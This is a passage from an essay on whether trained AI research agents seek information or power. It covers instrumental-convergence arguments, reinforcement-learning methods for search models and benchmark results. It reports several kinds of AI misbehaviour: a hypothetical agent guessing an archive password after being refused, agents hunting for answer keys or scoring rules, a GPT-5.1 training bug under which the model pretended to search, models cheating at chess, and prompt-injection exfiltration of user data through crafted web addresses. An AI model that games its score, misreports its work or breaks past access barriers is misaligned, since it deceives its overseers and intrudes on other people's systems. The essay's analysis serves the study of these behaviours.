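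Developers reward a research agent for ending its run with an answer, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent will resist finishing. Most arbitrary reward functions would favour avoiding any particular final state, including handing in an answer, but developers don't choose reward functions arbitrarily. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which the first step towards more power is a detour for most reward functions, and they say their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

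### Costs and short-lived goals

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if a research agent is penalized 0.02 for each call, being free to choose its sources doesn't justify reading all of them.

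The drawbacks that matter here are those that lower the system's score. A publisher pays for the server that answers a page request, and the user may lose an account if a website objects to automated visits. Neither affects the system's decision to make a request unless the developer includes it in the score or the system has learned to take it into account.

Gallow also imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve itself or hoard resources, because doing so would delay the delivery. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends into the future. A system whose run ends in a few minutes has little reason to gather money or protect itself for next year, which is a good objection to applying the whole list of drives to research agents.

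That argument is weaker against seeking information during the run. Bostrom describes an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to check that there really are 32. If checking has no downside and nothing else would be more useful, the agent never has a reason to stop. Answering a question can give a system the same reason to keep checking. In the earlier example, five independent sources would raise the expected score to 0.991, and more sources would raise it further without it ever reaching 1. A deadline limits how long the system can check but gives it no reason to check less before then.

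### Habits instead of calculation

A language model may search because similar searches preceded good answers in training, without calculating the value of information each time, much as an experienced doctor orders a test. If so, theorems about ideal reasoners may seem irrelevant.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) addresses part of this objection by dropping the assumption that decisions are optimal. It extends the results to a wide range of decision procedures that people can direct towards different outcomes by changing a setting. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the idea to training, and predicts that learned policies tend to seek power for most reward functions insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. The prediction may not hold for a policy that has learned something else.

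If training rewards a research agent's whole runs for their final answers, it strengthens the habits that led to useful information, whether or not the model calculates anything. The formula then describes what training favours, but in unfamiliar situations the model's habits may depart from it in either direction. The model may give up at the first refusal when an easy alternative exists, or keep trying to open a page it no longer needs.

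A research agent's possible actions already include many ways around a barrier, so a related objection based on chess programs doesn't apply to it. An ordinary chess program searches only over moves, and stopping someone from unplugging the computer isn't a move.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow's main argument concerns an AI whose desires we know nothing about. He represents its desires by giving each possible outcome a random value, and asks which choices become more likely. In a single decision between two acts, neither is more likely, because for every set of desires that favours one act, an equally likely set favours the other.

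He does find some biases when the AI has more than two options or makes a series of decisions. It tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, to keep its current desires in many cases, and to make choices that allow for more choices later. Suppose it can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose from 99 others. The first prize has only a 1% chance of being the one it wants most, so it will probably wait.

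This differs from seeking power or survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an AI can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and it gets the same choice again each time it survives. The bias towards later choices makes it more likely to play. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. Even the bias towards keeping desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

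Developers, however, train a research agent to produce answers that score well, so its goal is not random. Gallow grants that it is fair to expect training for a task to make a desire to perform that task more likely. A system with this goal would look for the relevant page, whatever most possible minds would want. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments also need an account of what it means to promote a goal. For a research agent, a step promotes the goal if it raises the expected score.

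Gallow's objection is therefore much stronger against predictions of catastrophe than against the prediction that a research agent will seek information. The example with two sources doesn't depend on what an unknown superintelligence would want.

### What to look for in the record of a run

If the argument is right, a research agent should make more tool calls when it is less certain of the answer. For a system evenly divided between two answers, consulting a source that is right 90% of the time raises the chance of answering correctly by 40 percentage points. At 80% confidence the gain is 10 points, and at 90% or above the source adds nothing by itself. The agent should also make few calls on a very hard question if no available source can help. Equally long searches on easy and hard questions would count against the prediction.

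The argument also predicts that a system refused access to a page will keep trying, and that it will try harder the more the page would add to its answer. An experimenter could test this by putting the figure the system needs on an open page and seeing whether the attempts stop. If the system reads the open page, has good reason to trust it, and still keeps trying the blocked one, habit is a better explanation than the value of the information.

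Finally, a system that aims at a high score has a reason to look for the answer key or the scoring rule. In the example, an answer key would raise the expected score from 0.60 to 1, a gain of 0.40, which is more than any ordinary source would add. Knowing the scoring rule could help even without the answers, for example if long reports score higher or a figure must be in particular units.

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro explained that whether a system gains by changing its own score depends on its goal. A chess robot that keeps a count of its wins can change the number and stop playing if its goal is to make that number as large as possible, but doing so achieves nothing if its goal is to win games.

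A research agent that reads an answer key could be trying to score well or to find the truth, because a key is also good evidence of the truth. A key with a mistake in it would better distinguish the two goals. If the agent has already found convincing evidence of the right answer and still copies the mistake, it is probably trying to score well.

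## How research models are built and trained

Training largely determines whether a research agent pursues the truth, a high score or neither. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies publish little about this training, so most of what outsiders know in detail comes from smaller models whose makers release their methods and code.

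### A run as a sequence of decisions

ReAct already had thoughts, actions and observations, and reinforcement learning adds a score. The state s is the context, which starts as the question x. An action a is a stretch of text that ends in a tool call or an answer, and o is the observation that follows:

s₀ = x,  sₜ₊₁ = (sₜ, aₜ, oₜ),  R = r(x, answer)

The model receives a single reward, R, after its final answer. R is an outcome reward because it depends on that answer and not on the steps that led to it.

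In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family in this way. The model writes until it ends a search query or an answer with a special marker. After a query, the software runs the search, inserts the top three passages and lets the model continue. If the model stops without completing a query or an answer, the software inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." as though the model had written it. The run ends when the model answers or reaches a fixed number of actions. An answer earns 1 if it exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

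Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

𝔼[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

where y is the whole run and D measures how far the model has drifted from the version it started as, π₀. The second term keeps the model from changing too much. Neither term mentions the number of searches, whether a website's owner allowed them, or what they did to anyone else's computer.

A developer could add such terms, but the state contains only text that reached the model. In the parking-permit example, the half-finished application is on the council's computer, and the context contains only the returned page. If that page doesn't mention the application, a score calculated from the context can't account for it.

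### Why web pages don't count as the model's behaviour

The record of a run is a long string of tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, software calculates how to change the model's parameters to make each token more or less likely. These changes reduce a quantity called the loss.

Some tokens in the record came from the model and others from web pages. If the loss covered all of them, training on a successful run that retrieved a Wikipedia passage would make the model more likely to write passages like it. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens so that only the tokens the model wrote count toward the loss. With this mask, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% correct across seven sets of questions, compared with 34.3% without it.

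*R-Search* (2025) applies the same mask to retrieved documents but not to the model's own notes on them. Because the model generates the notes, training can improve how it selects and condenses evidence.

The mask exists for practical reasons, but it also separates what a system does, such as writing a search query, from what happens to it, such as receiving the results. That distinction is useful in the argument about agency. The results still affect everything the model does next, because it reads them.

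### Four runs and one score each

A popular training method is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to *DeepSeekMath*, a paper about mathematical reasoning. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, which *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

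Suppose the question is what year a certain bridge opened, and the model makes four attempts.

| Run | What the model does | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Searches, opens the bridge authority's page and gives the right year | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Answers from memory and gets the year wrong | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Searches, opens the same page and misreads the year | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Searches, repeats the search, guesses a password for a newspaper archive and fails, then finds the year in an open encyclopedia | 1 | +1 |

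The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the average squared distance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A correct run therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

Every token the model wrote in a run gets that run's advantage. In the fourth run, training reinforces the password guess as much as the visit to the encyclopedia, even though the guess was unwanted and contributed nothing. In the third run, training discourages opening the right page, even though the model made its mistake later.

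Much of this cancels out over many runs. Let p be the share of runs that succeed, and let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of successful and failed runs that contain a particular step. If we ignore differences in length and limits on the size of each update, the average push on that step is

√(p(1 − p)) · (q₁ − q₀)

Training strengthens a step if it is more common in successful runs than in failed ones. If a model tries to guess the password to an archive, a guess that sometimes works will appear more often in successful runs, so training will strengthen it. A guess that never works should appear equally often in both, so on average training will neither strengthen nor weaken it. Training can also strengthen a useless habit if it accompanies a useful one. For example, the most persistent runs might contain both more repeated searches and more correct answers, and training would then strengthen the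 repeated searches even if they didn't help.

A run's advantage also depends on the other results in its group. If all four runs succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If only the fourth run had succeeded, its advantage would have been +1.73 instead of +1, so training reinforces an unwanted step more strongly when it is part of a rare success.

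Other methods assign credit more finely. Jin and colleagues mostly used proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm in which a second network estimates how well a run is going at each point. A step that doesn't improve the estimate can then earn less than one that does. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.431 with this algorithm and 0.350 with GRPO, though GRPO did slightly better on a version already trained to follow instructions. GRPO learned faster, but its rewards collapsed after many steps. Both algorithms base the reward on the final answer, so a break-in still earns credit if it makes a correct answer more likely.

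### How developers reward searching

The Search-R1 prompt let the model search any number of times but did not tell it to search. For the first 100 training steps, the model's responses got shorter as it dropped filler words. Then it began to search more often, and its rewards rose considerably. In value-of-information terms, a model should search more when searching has no penalty and its memory is poor. The same model averaged only 0.276 when Jin and colleagues trained it to reason without a search engine. The searches used a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018, so the model could learn to do research without visiting live websites.

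Exact matching doesn't work for a long report. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, therefore used rubrics, which are lists of criteria with weights. Their model has 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate about 16,000 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5, and then practised with real tool calls on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. A second language model judged each criterion J as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score was

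S = Σ wₖJₖ / Σ wₖ, where the lower sum covers only positive weights

Suppose a rubric has two positive criteria, each with weight 1, and the answer fully meets one and half meets the other. The score is 0.75. If a negative criterion of weight −1 also applies in full, the score drops to 0.25.

The negative criteria are meant to catch reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task better. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word to improve the citation score. They couldn't foresee every such trick, so they had a language model read the latest runs throughout training and write new criteria. Training with fixed criteria gave average scores up to two points lower. The researchers also gave separate, smaller rewards for format, searching and citations, so the model earned some credit directly for searching.

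Shao and colleagues limited their model, DR Tulu, to ten tool calls per run. It averaged 65.6 on four tests of long answers, while OpenAI's deep research averaged 64.9. On scientific questions, 90% of DR Tulu's calls went to a search engine for papers, while on general questions about 55% went to web search and browsing. This variation is some evidence that the model learned more than a fixed routine, although it may have picked up part of the pattern from GPT-5.

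*SearchArt* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, describes a larger model with 27 billion parameters and a more elaborate reward. The team selected questions that a baseline model couldn't answer from memory in any of several attempts, then discarded example runs with fewer than three turns, a turn being one exchange with the tools. The choice of questions alone favours searching, because the model rarely practises on questions it should answer immediately.

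During reinforcement learning, the team found the opposite problem. Many runs filled the available context with repetitive searches and never produced an answer. The reward therefore has three parts:

R = R(outcome) + λ₁R(format) + λ₂R(turns)

The last part depends on the share of its allowed turns that a run uses. It is near −1 for a run that stops at once, rises to 1, stays there for a while and falls back to −1 at the limit. The team also added a penalty for redundant calls.

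The *SearchArt* reward differs from a fixed penalty per call, which always favours the shorter of two runs with the same answer. It gives a correct answer a higher score after a moderate number of turns than when the model answers immediately, so it can reward searching even when searching doesn't improve the answer. A tendency to run many searches may therefore be a product of the reward, and anyone treating it as a sign of goal-directedness has to rule out that explanation first.

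### What OpenAI disclosed about deep research

According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company built new datasets of browsing tasks to train the model. Through reinforcement learning on these tasks, the model learned to search, click, scroll, interpret files, use Python and combine material from many websites. Some tasks had known answers, and others were open-ended and came with rubrics. A reasoning model graded the responses against these answers or rubrics.

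The open systems use broadly the same method. The card does not name the training algorithm or explain whether OpenAI rewarded or penalised tool calls, or considered the intermediate steps. It lists "increased reliance on search" among its measures against invented facts, so OpenAI evidently wanted the model to search more.

According to the card, a second model, a version of o3-mini with its own instructions, writes the summaries of thoughts like those in the plasmon run.

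Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, gave more detail in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Fulford said that much of research is impossible to predict, so no script could be as flexible as a model that learns by doing whole tasks. She found the model smart about "the next thing to look for or get around". Tobin said his main lesson from machine learning was that "you get what you optimize for". He was encouraging people to train directly for the result they want, but the lesson also applies to the password guess.

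### Limits built into the tools

According to OpenAI, in February 2025 it blocked deep research from constructing arbitrary web addresses and navigating to them, and ran the model's Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without internet access. The first restriction was a defence against prompt injection, in which text on a web page is disguised as an instruction. Without it, a hostile page might get the model to send a user's password or access key to an attacker's server by including it in a web address.

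Both limits remove an option instead of penalising it, and Tobin recommended the same approach in the Sequoia Capital interview. He said that if a model must not touch a certain database, it is better to write that rule in code than to train it into the model.

In the plasmon run, the model twice considered looking for a cached copy, and both times its next request was a search. A person would probably have typed in the address of an archive instead. The first limit may explain this difference too.

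OpenAI has since made the rule about addresses more precise. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the website the full address, which websites commonly log. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, ChatGPT can now freely open any address that OpenAI's own crawler has come across, but treats one that it has just composed as unsafe. Similarly, the tool that Anthropic's Claude uses to fetch pages opens only addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned, according to Willison (2026).

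OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* extends the check to searches and page visits in deep research. If a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. Suggesting another way is sensible when the user wants an answer, but it means that agents are sometimes designed to look for another route after a refusal. It would therefore be unfair to count every such attempt as evidence of a drive for access.

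All of these rules protect the user's data. They do not establish whether the owner of a website wants automated visitors.

### Six hundred calls in a row

With o3, tool calls became part of the model's ordinary reasoning. OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and o4-mini both how and when to use tools, and described the models as deploying tools "based on desired outcomes". That description is close to the definition of an agent, though it comes from a product announcement. A month later, OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* (2025) announced the same ability for outside developers, along with a background mode for long runs.

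The best-known figure for o3 comes from the launch broadcast on 16 April 2025, in which a speaker said that OpenAI had seen o3 make "like 600 tool calls in a row" while trying to solve a very difficult problem. The quotation is from a machine transcript, Coconote's *OpenAI's New AI Models Overview*, which doesn't label the speakers. Buntz (2025), who reported on the event for a trade magazine, attributes the remark to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Buntz writes that o3 issued the calls to reach a solution, which suggests that it found one, but in the transcript the speaker says only that o3 was "trying" to solve the problem.

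Brockman's remark is good evidence that very long runs occurred, but not that they were typical or involved the web. He did not name the task or the tools. Later in the broadcast, a researcher said that o3 averaged 37 interactions with an isolated computer on a software repair test, and sometimes made more than 100. A run of 600 calls could have consisted entirely of commands on such a computer. In that case, it would have affected fewer outside computers than the plasmon run did with its nineteen requests.

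Another researcher showed o3 solving a mathematics problem by brute force, then finding a more elegant solution and checking it. According to the Coconote transcript, she said the team had not directly trained the model to use such strategies and it had learned them "organically". An outcome reward leaves the choice of strategy open, so one would expect this result. Developers therefore discover many of their model's behaviors by observing it.

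### Four ways to arrange the work

In a fixed workflow, people lay out the steps and a language model makes some of the choices within them. Tobin told Sequoia Capital that he had built such systems at a startup, and that they were quick to prototype but soon failed in real use because nobody could anticipate every situation. Fulford still recommended fixed workflows for predictable work.

The evidence from open models is more mixed than Tobin's account suggests. WebThinker averaged 28.9 on the four tests of Shao and colleagues when it worked on its own, and 50.2 inside a human-designed workflow for writing reports. Its developers had trained it mainly on questions with short answers. DR Tulu, a quarter of WebThinker's size, reached 65.6 without a fixed workflow after training on long answers. Letting a model choose its own steps seems to help when its training matches the task. Fixed workflows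 also tended to treat simple factual questions as if they called for a report.

DR Tulu uses the second design, in which a single model runs the whole loop, with the whole record in one context. This design is the easiest to describe as a single decision-maker.

In a team of sub-agents, several copies of a model or several different models share the work. For long reports in *SearchArt*, a planner builds an outline and gathers evidence, then writers draft the chapters in parallel. People chose this division of labour, but the planner determines the outline and each writer determines its own sentences. This makes it less clear which part would be the agent, since a writer might only be carrying out instructions while the team as a whole works toward an answer.

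In the fourth design, the model writes a program that performs many searches at once. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) provide an open version in *OpenSAC* and credit the idea to the search company Perplexity, which calls it Search as Code. In one example, the model had to collect six monthly labour statistics for four American states over half a year. It wrote one program to search for all the series together, looked through the sources, then wrote another program to download the data from two official databases and extract the figures.

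Liu and colleagues compared this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using its built-in search. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, accuracy rose from 82% to 85%, and the average time fell from 473 seconds to 330. On WideSearch, which asks for large tables of information, quality fell by about one point and time fell by 30%.

With this design, one program can open a hundred pages, so the number of actions no longer equals the number of requests. The model also commits to those requests before seeing any results, so within a batch the system resembles a fixed workflow, except that the model has just written it. The design removes the separation in OpenAI's 2025 sandbox, because code can now both compose an address and fetch it.

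### What training documents reveal about goals

These documents are good evidence of what developers rewarded and which actions a model could take. They also provide some evidence that the models meet Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test, under which an agent would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Search-R1 searched more during training, where searching led to rewards. If the search engine had returned nonsense, the same training would presumably have taught the model to stop searching. This is adaptation by the model and its training process together, over thousands of runs, not by the model alone.

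The documents are not enough to determine whether the finished model adapts in this way during a single run. The same training could give equal rewards to a model that estimates whether a page would help before opening it and to one that opens three pages by default.

A description of the intended reward may not match the reward the model received in training. In a passage reposted by a forum user, Jayjader, OpenAI describes a bug in the training of GPT-5.1 that accidentally rewarded superficial use of web tools. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, so a count of its browser calls would have overstated how much research it did. This behaviour made up most of the model's deception at deployment.

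Experiments can test for goals more directly by changing what an action is worth. In *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, models played noughts and crosses or chess against a computer opponent, with command-line access that let them cheat. They could also give up some of their points for a legitimate hint, and the researchers varied how many points it required. The most capable models' cheating rate rose smoothly as the hint required more points. A model that cheated purely out of habit would cheat at about the same rate regardless of the number of points. Less capable models, such as OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, did not show this increase.

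## Experiments on whether more tool calls give better answers

A model trained with outcome rewards should learn to search more if searching produces more correct answers. To test this, researchers need questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to grade. Most use BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 such questions with short answers, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

OpenRouter's *BrowseComp*, a results page from a company that sells access to many models, reproduces a question that OpenAI made public. The question asks for a humorous fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, received help from selfless ascetics in his backstory, and had a television show between the 1960s and 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. Many characters fit one or two of these clues, but once someone suggests Plastic Man, a few searches can confirm all of them. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of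 Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between finding and checking an answer with GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model. On BrowseComp, the model needed about 75 tool calls to find an answer and 18 to check one.

### From 2% to over 90%

In OpenAI's 2025 results, GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, got 1.9% of the questions right with browsing. The early reasoning model o1 got 9.9% right even without browsing. Deep research got 51.5% right, while people solved about 29% within two hours.

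By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.8% and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 90.4%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. R&D World (2026) gives 88.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 working alone and 93.3% for several copies working together. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that some answers have leaked onto the public web, which may inflate recent scores.

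Between 2025 and 2026, the models learned more facts, reasoned better, used better search engines and made more tool calls, so the rise in scores can't be credited to any one of these changes. Separating their effects requires experiments that vary one factor at a time.

### The same model with a larger budget

When OpenAI launched deep research, it published a chart of the model's pass rate on internal expert-level tasks against the maximum number of tool calls. The pass rate rises with the limit, on axes that go up to 20% and 100 calls. OpenAI said the model does better the more it browses and thinks about what it finds. The chart doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each, because every result also gives the model something new to think about.

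OpenRouter ran a public test of the same kind in August 2026. It kept the model and search engine fixed and changed how many turns the model could take. These are the results with Perplexity's search engine:

| Maximum turns | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cost per question, Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 35.8% | 46.3% | $0.14 |
| 5 | 66.5% | 65.2% | $0.51 |
| 25 | 89.0% | 82.4% | $0.99 |

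Raising the limit from one turn to five added almost 8 points per extra turn to Claude Opus 5's score, and raising it from five to 25 added about 1 point per extra turn. The models read only excerpts from search results and could not open pages or run code, yet Claude Opus 5 came within two points of the score in OpenAI's table.

The one-turn scores probably understate what the models knew, because a run that reaches its limit without answering scores zero. This happened on the Plastic Man question, where a run with a small budget made two broad searches and then ended. OpenRouter also used different numbers of questions for different settings, so small differences in the table mean little.

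OpenRouter also tested a single-search system like the one in the California example. Claude Opus 5 scored 11% to 12% with this system, though at a lower reasoning effort setting.

Models don't always make more tool calls when they are allowed to. When Zeng and colleagues raised the limit for Qwen3-2507, an open model from Alibaba, from 15 calls to 50, the model made only slightly more calls, and its accuracy sometimes fell. They then tried budget forcing, in which the software waits for the model to give a final answer, then grants it more calls and tells it to explore other approaches. One round more than doubled GLM-4.5's tool use and raised its accuracy from 19% to 27%. Several rounds raised Qwen3-2507's accuracy from 8% to 18%. Forcing the models further eventually made them less accurate.

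The test used a random sample of 100 questions, so GLM-4.5's gain amounts to only eight questions, although the other model improved too.

Good's theorem rules out such a decline for an ideal reasoner with free evidence, but these models are not ideal reasoners. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a very long record makes it hard for them to reason coherently. The instruction to continue may also do harm by itself, because the software gives it whether or not the first answer was right, and a model could take it as a hint that the answer was wrong.

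### Thirty-two attempts at one question

Running a system several times separately avoids the problem of one very long record. When Zeng and colleagues ran GLM-4.5 once per question, it was right 16% of the time. In 32 attempts, it found the right answer at least once for 67% of the questions. Choosing its most frequent answer gave the right one for only 41%, so the system often found the right answer but failed to pick it. The formula for the value of information doesn't account for this failure, because it assumes that a system picks the best answer after seeing the evidence.

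Extra calls helped more when they were used to check answers. Raising GLM-4.5's accuracy from 30% to 40% took roughly 500 more calls when the model only searched for answers, but about 100 when a second copy used searches to check the candidate answers.

Repeated runs also modestly improved OpenAI's results on GAIA, the benchmark that includes the plasmon question. Taking the most common answer from 64 runs raised deep research's average score from 67.4% to 72.6%.

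### A library that stays the same

A score from the live web depends on the search engine and on what is online that day, as well as on the model. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a fixed collection of 100,195 documents covering 830 of the BrowseComp questions. The researchers gave o3 each question with its answer and had it look for supporting pages. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking those pages and searching for missing ones. The researchers also added misleading pages from Google searches on parts of each question. They dropped questions without complete evidence, so the remaining ones may be somewhat easier than the full set.

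The models searched this collection with either BM25, an older method that matches words, or a neural search engine that matches meaning.

| Model | Accuracy, word matching | Searches | Accuracy, neural search | Searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 23.2 | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 25.9 | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 11.2 | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 10.4 | 35.4% | 8.7 |
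| Search-R1, 32 billion parameters | 3.9% | 1.8 | 10.4% | 1.7 |

With the better search engine, every model made fewer searches and was more accurate, and GPT-4.1's accuracy more than doubled. A high number of calls can therefore be a sign of poor results.

The models that searched most were also the most accurate, but they were stronger in other ways too. A fairer comparison uses one model at three levels of reasoning effort. With neural search, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B answered 13.4% of questions correctly with 1.9 searches per question, 29.9% with 13.6 and 34.6% with 23.9. The first 12 or so additional searches came with a gain of more than 16 percentage points, and the next 10 or so with a gain of less than 5. Higher effort also makes the model reason for longer, so the extra searches may not explain the whole improvement.

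Some kinds of tool calls help accuracy more than others. The models normally saw only the beginning of each document. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, it opened fewer than two per question, and its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

Chen and colleagues then removed the search and gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question. It answered 93.5% correctly. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model that got 10.4% with neural search, reached 83.3%. Nearly all the difficulty of BrowseComp therefore lies in finding the documents, and the answering model doesn't have to find them itself. This supports the earlier objection to Gwern's superset argument, that a tool can match an agent if a patient assistant fetches its pages. But the assistance here was expensive, and o3 already had the answers when it looked for the evidence.

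A research agent that chooses its own steps usually has side effects on publishers, because it contacts their websites. With the fixed collection, GPT-5 chose about 22 searches per question and answered 70% of the questions correctly without contacting any website.

### Searching or confirming a guess

A model that answers correctly after twenty searches may not have needed them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests this by giving six recent models the BrowseComp questions without tools, with four attempts per question. MiniMax M2.5 was right at least once on 44.5% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the lowest-scoring model, on 20.4%. Allowing four attempts makes lucky guesses more likely, but these scores are still far too high for a test that supposedly requires search. OpenRouter's claim that BrowseComp is hard to shortcut through memorization is therefore too strong.

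In a second experiment, the models could search the BrowseComp-Plus collection, but the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. The average score, again with four attempts, fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models would have done much better if they had ignored the search tool, which Good's theorem assumes they can do.

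The researchers conclude that the models use search mainly to confirm guesses and lose direction when they can't. But the test is harsher than an ordinary failed search, because many of the remaining documents were meant to mislead. A model that withheld an unconfirmed guess would also have scored zero, though many users would prefer no answer to an unconfirmed one.

The researchers also traced where the content of each query came from. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's own thinking, not in a search result. This can be competent research, as when a person guesses Plastic Man from the clues and then looks him up. It is more worrying that when a search returned a document supporting the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

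The researchers wrote 335 new questions to prevent models from relying on memory. The questions depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, such as sports results, earthquakes and newly disclosed software flaws. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 43.2%, compared with 72.1% on BrowseComp, an older test. All eleven models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score but beat five of the other models on the new questions.

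People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the two tests were about equally hard for them. The models therefore probably scored lower on the new questions because they had no help from memory. The search tools could also explain some of the difference, if very recent pages are harder to reach through them than through a person's browser.

A model has to look up recent and obscure facts, but how much it needs to look up older ones depends on what it learned in training. R&D World's figures for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, show the same pattern. Tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 41.4% to 52.2%, but raised the score of Claude Mythos 5, which had learned more in training, only from 59.0% to 64.5%.

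Run lengths fit the value-of-information argument, which implies fewer calls when a system is already fairly sure. On BrowseComp, many runs ended after very few turns. Few runs were that short on the new questions, where the models had no guess to confirm.

### When the search results are bad

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query, to control how often a document was irrelevant, false, or apparently from a disreputable site. It tested twelve systems on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 200 from HotpotQA, an older set of questions that each require several Wikipedia articles. Each system could make up to 100 tool calls per run.

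With good documents, the systems answered 66% of the questions correctly on average. When every document was bad in one of the three ways, they answered 30% correctly, even though the average work per run, measured by combining the amount of text and the number of searches, nearly doubled.

The systems failed differently when given bad documents. GPT-5-mini at high effort was right in only 27% of runs, but it gave a wrong or malformed answer in just 4%. In the rest, it either abstained or ran out of calls. Search-R1 was right in 35% of runs and gave a wrong or malformed answer in 63%. Most people would rather rely on GPT-5-mini, even though Search-R1 was more accurate.

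Search-R1's accuracy also barely changed with how suspicious the sites looked, staying between 78% and 80%. The documents in that part of the experiment were still accurate, so relying on suspicious sites did no harm. Accuracy might fall a great deal on the real web, where such sites may be wrong.

Even when every relevant document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so it must have drawn on memory. On BrowseComp-Plus, the systems' scores fell almost to zero, and they were also close to zero when the systems had to answer without search. These results seem to contradict *LiveBrowseComp*, possibly because large models can recall answers that small models have to search for. The open models in *LiveBrowseComp* had at least 230 billion parameters, while those in *DeepStress* had at most 8 billion, and the GPT models in *DeepStress* were OpenAI's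 small versions.

### Whether a model knows when it is right

Models tested on BrowseComp give a percentage confidence with each answer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it is 90% confident in a group of answers and only 40% are correct, its calibration error for that group is 50 points.

With neural search on BrowseComp-Plus, calibration error was 9 points for GPT-5, 13 for Claude Opus 4 and 55 for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were almost equally accurate, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its confidence can be trusted. When OpenAI launched deep research, it acknowledged that the system often failed to convey uncertainty accurately.

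Giving a model more information doesn't reliably improve its calibration. GPT-4.1 gave more correct answers once it could open whole documents, but its calibration error stayed at about 54 points. The better search engine made o3 more accurate but raised its calibration error from 13 points to 17. Chen and colleagues found that calibration tends to improve with reasoning effort, but mainly in the smaller gpt-oss model, whose error fell from 36 points to 28. The larger model's error hardly changed. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

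Poor calibration distorts a system's estimate of how long it should search. In the earlier example with two possible answers, a source that is right 90% of the time adds nothing once the system is 90% confident. A system that is 90% confident but right only a third of the time would therefore stop too early, even if it applied the formula perfectly. This may partly explain why budget forcing helped at first. But poor calibration can't fully explain how long models search. The larger gpt-oss model at high effort had a calibration error of 40 points, three times that of Claude Opus 4, yet it made 18 searches per question, compared with Claude's 10.

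### Accuracy and agency

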